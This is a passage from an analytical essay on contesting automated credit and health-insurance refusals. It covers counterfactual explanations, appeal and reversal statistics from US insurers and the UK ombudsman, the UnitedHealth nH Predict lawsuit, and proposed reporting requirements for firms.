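A lender whose letter had the same faults could tell the loan applicant that she would have passed with an income of €90,000 and no debts, which is true but useless. Or it could tell her that €34,000 would have been enough, which is false because she would score only 488 points. She might spend a year getting a raise and be refused again. Mayne and colleagues tested no credit decisions and used only two to four features per task, but the solution is simple enough that a lender needn't wait for better evidence. It should calculate the counterfactual by rerunning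 the system on altered files, and use the language model only to phrase the result.

A lender should test stated reasons in the same way. If the letter gives the debt ratio as the reason, the lender can lower the ratio, rerun the application several times and see whether the decision changes. It should also vary facts that ought not to matter, such as religion, across many applications. European courts require an account of the procedure that the firm actually applied, so a fluent but untested explanation is a legal risk as well as a poor basis for a challenge.

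### Gaming, trade secrets and too much information

Firms object that people who know how a model works will manipulate it. To pass, the applicant would need to lower her recorded debt ratio by six points, or €160 a month in repayments on her income. If she knew the formula, she could have a relative pay off a loan with repayments of that size, then borrow the money again after the approval. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find this kind of manipulation easier, so more openness could increase inequality.

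That is a good argument against publishing the formula but a weak one against showing her the file. Listing her three loans doesn't reveal the formula's weights, and she gains nothing by saying one is closed unless she can prove it. Some responses to an explanation also aren't manipulation. Someone who permanently pays off a loan has more money left each month and really is more likely to repay the next one. The objection is strongest for test queries and fraud detection.

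Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Three queries that return exact scores would expose the bank's whole scorecard, while a list of recorded values would expose only what the bank has on file about the customer. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could reveal proprietary information and that training several models would be costly, but they reply that if a firm can't support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions at all. In disputes about false data, though, a bank can usually protect its secrets and still allow a fair challenge, because the useful information is the customer's own.

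Critics also worry that customers will get more information than they can use. A letter with 1,023 counterfactuals would be worse than one with three. Few customers would know what to do with a θ of 0.4, though a figure like that may be more useful to the reviewer. The bank can avoid much of this problem by putting the recorded values and the main reason in the letter, and offering queries and further detail to anyone who asks.

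The simplest remedy, letting the customer check her own data, works for a scorecard with three features, whose values fit on a few lines. It largely stops working for a model that draws 2,000 features from bank statements. The bank could send her all 2,000 values, but she would be unlikely to notice the one that is wrong, and many might be statistical summaries that she couldn't check against anything she knows. The bank could group the features and list only those that affected the result most, but it would then rely on attribution methods that can rank the same features differently.

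## Whether customers challenge decisions and what happens when they do

Even if the bank's letter lists a loan the customer has repaid, she has to notice the mistake, write back and persist until somebody corrects the file. At Level 5, no employee looks at a refusal before it goes out, so her protection depends largely on what happens afterwards. The case for safeguards depends on most wrongly refused customers objecting and most of their objections succeeding, but firms publish little about how often either happens.

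### Appeals against American health insurers

The best figures come from health insurance in the United States, where insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, tracks these decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's insurance for older people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024.

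The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which look after people recovering from an illness or injury. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that the 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of these requests in June 2024.

A third set of figures covers treatment the patient has already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers selling individual plans through the federal website HealthCare.gov refused to pay about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

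| Refusals | Share that patients or their doctors appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Reversals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

The 34% figure is approximate because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed refusals, but its counts (165,863 of 262,982) come to 63%.

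These figures don't show whether AI influenced a refusal. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests and have long processed claims with automated systems, so AI probably influenced some refusals. But the data don't show whether insurers reverse those refusals more often than others.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the first figures for 2025, which again don't separate out decisions involving AI. The largest insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. The drop from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be real, because the new figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests and weights each insurer by its number of members.

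### Complaints about British lenders

British data are less useful for judging refusals of credit. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, upheld 26% of complaints in April to June 2026, or 30% excluding those about commission on car loans. These figures don't show how often customers challenge decisions, because there is no count of the decisions they could have complained about.

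Many of the lending complaints come from customers who say they should not have been given credit. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports about 22,800 credit card complaints in 2025/26, 8,800 of them alleging irresponsible or unaffordable lending. It also reports 32,900 complaints about current accounts, including 18,900 about fraud and scams, but these figures don't show how many concerned a closed or frozen account. The table in the Service's *Quarterly complaints data* sorts complaints by product and doesn't record whether software made the decision.

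The number of complaints also depends on who brings them. Professional representatives, such as claims companies, brought 13,200 complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable lending in the last quarter of 2024 but 4,800 a year later, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* explains that since April 2025 they have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Lenders may have started treating customers better, but the fee alone could have deterred many complaints.

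EU and UK law allow people to ask for a human to review an automated decision. The number who do so would be the most relevant figure, but neither regulators nor firms seem to publish it. The ICO's draft guidance recommends that firms track how often reviewers change decisions, so some firms may soon have the figures.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 2% of them dispute the result, and the lender reverses half of those disputed refusals. The 200 people who objected are not a random sample, because someone who knows that her file contains a false debt has more reason to object than someone who knows she has missed three payments. We therefore can't conclude from the reversals that half of all 10,000 refusals were wrong.

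If the lender's reviewers always reach the right answer, 100 of the 200 disputed refusals were wrong and 100 were right. Customers did not dispute the other 9,800, so the error rate across all 10,000 refusals could be anything from 1% to 99%. The following three cases all produce 200 disputes and 100 reversals.

| Wrong refusals among the 10,000 | Share of wrongly refused people who object | Share of correctly refused people who object | Wrong refusals that remain |
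|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 500 | 20% | about 1% | 400 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 2% | 4,900 |

In the first case, appeals correct every mistake and Level 5 looks safe. In the third, they correct one mistake in fifty. The lender can find out which case it is in by having someone review a random sample of *all* its refusals, including those that nobody disputed. It can then calculate

share of wrong refusals corrected = (share disputed × share of disputes reversed) ÷ error rate.

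If the sample shows an error rate of 5%, the result is (0.02 × 0.5) ÷ 0.05, or 20%.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* used expert reviews of a random sample of 250 refusals, issued by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019, to estimate that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, according to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. Using the reversal rate for appealed refusals as the error rate for all refusals would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold.

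Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of how well appeals worked. Of every 1,000 refusals, 130 were wrong. Patients or their doctors appealed 75, and insurers reversed about 60. If all 60 reversed refusals were among the 130 wrong ones, appeals corrected 46% of the errors and left 70 in place.

The true share was probably lower, because some appeals succeed when the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, and the refusal may have been right on the evidence the insurer had. The 13% is also uncertain. A simple random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the insurers and dates in the two sources don't match exactly.

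Even 46% would be a modest success, because an officer who caught 40% of wrong refusals beforehand, as in the earlier example, would do nearly as well and spare those customers the wait. Patients also have an advantage over borrowers, because doctors who want the treatment to go ahead often appeal for them. The woman who was refused €8,000 has no professional with a similar interest in her case.

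Reversal rates are an equally poor way to compare firms. In 2024, the insurer Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may have made its first decisions less carefully than Kaiser or been more generous on appeal, or Kaiser may have been less willing to correct its mistakes.

The rules on appeals can also affect how often insurers reverse their refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that HHS OIG has suggested this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully, which may help explain why they reverse more refusals there than in Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans. Automatic review can't be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid plans, which don't have it.

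### The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit

In the best-known American lawsuit over AI and insurance refusals, the estates of two deceased patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, accuse UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using an AI model to override doctors and refuse care to elderly people. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the companies knew the model had a "90% error rate", a figure based on how often refusals were reversed, and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 90% claim.

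Healthcare Dive reports that the lawsuit alleges more than 90% of the model's refusals that were appealed were overturned. If both figures in the complaint are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. That would prove 18 errors but leave 9,980 refusals untested, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether the model is usually wrong.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use the model, nH Predict, to decide coverage. In September 2026 it denied the allegations again in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves the question for later in the case.

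The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the 90% figure because it covers all refusals, not only those people appealed. But new rules or new staff at naviHealth could have caused the increase as easily as the software.

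HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in June 2024 and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. HHS OIG's summary doesn't mention AI. It says naviHealth's figures raise concerns about whether insurers properly train and oversee their contractors, and that the 95% reversal rate across all the insurers raises concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed.

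UnitedHealth accepts that Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records showed a broken leg and ankle, and that he had physical therapy that July. It also accepts that it refused to cover further care and never covered it, even after appeals were filed for him. An appeal can fail even when a customer uses every available safeguard, and the lawsuit will have to establish whether Lokken's appeals should have succeeded.

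### Who does not appeal

Many people don't know that they can challenge a decision. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% weren't sure and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was higher among people with Medicare (58%) than among those with marketplace plans (34%). Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

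Others can't wait for an appeal. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* reports that patients usually stay in hospital during an appeal over their next stage of care, often for five or six days, which increases their risk of infections and falls. A patient may reasonably prefer to go home without the care. Similarly, a borrower who needs a car by Monday may take a more expensive loan elsewhere, and her bank will never learn that its refusal was wrong.

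A low appeal rate doesn't show that the decisions were sound. In the government's own Medicare insurance in 2022, patients or providers appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport but only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment. Of those appeals, 63.9% succeeded for equipment, compared with 26.3% for ambulance transport. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed equipment refusals, or perhaps many others would have won if they had tried. Reviewing a random sample of the equipment refusals would show which.

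The people who give up may also be the ones who most need the decision changed. Huq's worry that wealth and education determine who appeals is relevant here, as is the ICO's warning about people in precarious financial situations. If these customers object less often, a lender's appeals staff will see relatively few of the errors that affect them. If the lender then used successful appeals to improve its model, the model would get better mainly for the kinds of customers who appeal successfully.

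A bank could encourage more people to object by telling them in the refusal letter how often objections succeed, for example that it reversed half of the refusals disputed last year. Some people with weak cases would also object, so the reversal rate would probably fall even as the bank corrected more mistakes.

### Which process customers consider fair

Surveys show that people are uneasy about automated decisions but provide much less evidence about what would reassure them. In the 2024 government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. That 91% could include both people who want automated refusals banned and people who would be satisfied with a good appeals desk.

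The ICO also commissioned research on automated recruitment. Participants cared a great deal about fairness, transparency and meaningful human oversight, but said they had a limited understanding of how the systems worked. They wanted to know when employers used these systems and how the systems reached decisions. Job applicants may not want the same things as borrowers, though both have reason to ask whether a person reviewed their application.

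*The role of review bodies in AI contestation in fostering customer trust* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a study of how customers rate human, AI and mixed review bodies, inside and outside the firm, for fairness, empathy and trust. The abstract gives no sample size, effect sizes or results, so it doesn't show whether a program that corrects a debt ratio within minutes would satisfy a customer as much as a person who takes a week.

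Any such experiment has to separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the result, because people who win tend to like the process. Suppose that 90% of people who win their appeal call it fair and 30% of those who lose do, no matter who reviewed the case. If human reviewers reverse half of the refusals, 60% of customers will call the process fair. If AI reviewers reverse only 30%, the figure will be 48%. Human review would look 12 percentage points fairer even though customers had no preference between the two. Researchers should therefore compare customers who got the same result.

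Even a clear preference for human reviewers wouldn't show that they correct more errors. Customers also need the review to change something, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for reviews to lead to remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". A bank that corrects a customer's file but keeps using the faulty register has fixed only the outcome.

### Remedies that don't depend on each customer

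A bank can look for wrong refusals without waiting for complaints. HHS OIG's sample is a good model because its reviewers found both errors and their causes. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents when the patient's records already supported the request.

HHS OIG also sampled 250 refusals to pay for services and estimated that 18% of refused payment requests met the rules. Most of these errors happened because an employee overlooked something, such as a document, or because a system was not programmed or updated correctly. A lender that checked only its AI's decisions could therefore miss many other mistakes.

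Suppose the lender with 10,000 refusals has an officer review 200 of them, chosen at random, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. If she finds ten errors, the lender can estimate an error rate of 5%, give or take about three percentage points, and correct those ten cases immediately. The roughly 490 other people wrongly refused aren't helped directly, but they may benefit if the review reveals why the errors happened.

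The lender can help more of them by searching for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. If a customer proves that a credit register still lists a loan she has repaid, the lender can check its other refusals against the records of the company that made the loan. Suppose it finds 150 applicants with the same problem, and 60 of them pass when rescored. The lender would then correct 61 refusals because of one customer's letter, compared with 100 from all the individual disputes together.

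A firm has little financial reason to make that search. It can reverse the refusals of customers who complain, which keeps their complaints from going further, and leave the other refusals in place. The nursing facility figures are consistent with this. Of every 120 refusals, patients and their doctors appealed about 22 and insurers reversed about 21 of those, so about 99 stood. A regulator could require firms to search for similar cases after a reversal that reveals a shared cause, though this would not find one-off errors.

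Customers can also sue together. In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also provide records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care, and of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the model. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. A patient who appealed alone would be very unlikely to obtain the documents the court ordered released.

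The lawsuit may also lead a court to enforce a promise of human involvement. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its members, in which the company said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A bank could face a similar claim if it tells borrowers that an officer considers every application but a program makes the decisions.

Such lawsuits are slow, though. The estates sued in November 2023, and by September 2026 the court had still not certified the case as a class action, which would let the named plaintiffs represent everyone affected. UnitedHealth argues that certification would be inappropriate. Collective action can expose a faulty system and compensate people later, but it takes too long to help a patient who needs a nursing facility now.

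Complaints to an ombudsman are faster, and a representative can bring many at once, but some representatives send in weak cases. In 2024/25, representatives withdrew or abandoned more than a third of their complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2025/26. The fee charged to representatives may have discouraged speculative complaints, though it could also deter them from taking good cases worth little money.

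### What firms would have to publish

To show whether appeals protect customers well enough for Level 5, a lender would have to publish five figures for each kind of significant decision:

- how many people it refused, and whether an AI system made, recommended or informed the refusals;
- how many people objected, and how long they waited for an answer;
- how many refusals it reversed, and whether the reason was false data, a missing fact, a fault in the model or goodwill;
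- how many errors it found in a random sample of refusals that nobody had disputed;
- how many similar cases it corrected after a successful objection.

Existing rules provide part of this. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already collects complaints data from firms every six months, and it publishes figures for individual firms that report at least 500 complaints in that time (*Firm complaints data 2025 H2*). The bank in the earlier example, with 30 objections a month, would have only 180 in six months, so its figures could go unpublished.

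American insurers now have to publish their reversal rates, but KFF points out that they may give percentages without the underlying counts. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of refusals on appeal might have rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers also don't have to break the results down by type of treatment or give the reasons. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. The figures insurers must now publish don't show whether AI was used in a refusal.

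The random sample matters most, because without it nobody can calculate what share of wrong refusals are corrected on appeal. It also makes the other figures harder to manipulate. A firm could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more objections, but more uncorrected errors would then show up in the sample. The people who review the sample should therefore not report to the managers whose decisions they are checking.

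A lender could also compare Level 4 with Level 5 directly. It would randomly send half of its 10,000 proposed refusals to an officer first and let the rest go out automatically, with a right to appeal. Suppose 250 of the proposals in each half (5%) are wrong. If the officer catches 40% of the errors in her half, 150 remain, or 3% of the proposals. If appeals correct 20% of the errors in the other half, 200 remain, or 4%. The lender would need to check more than 5,000 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, but each half has only 5,000. A regulator could reach that number by pooling the results of several lenders.
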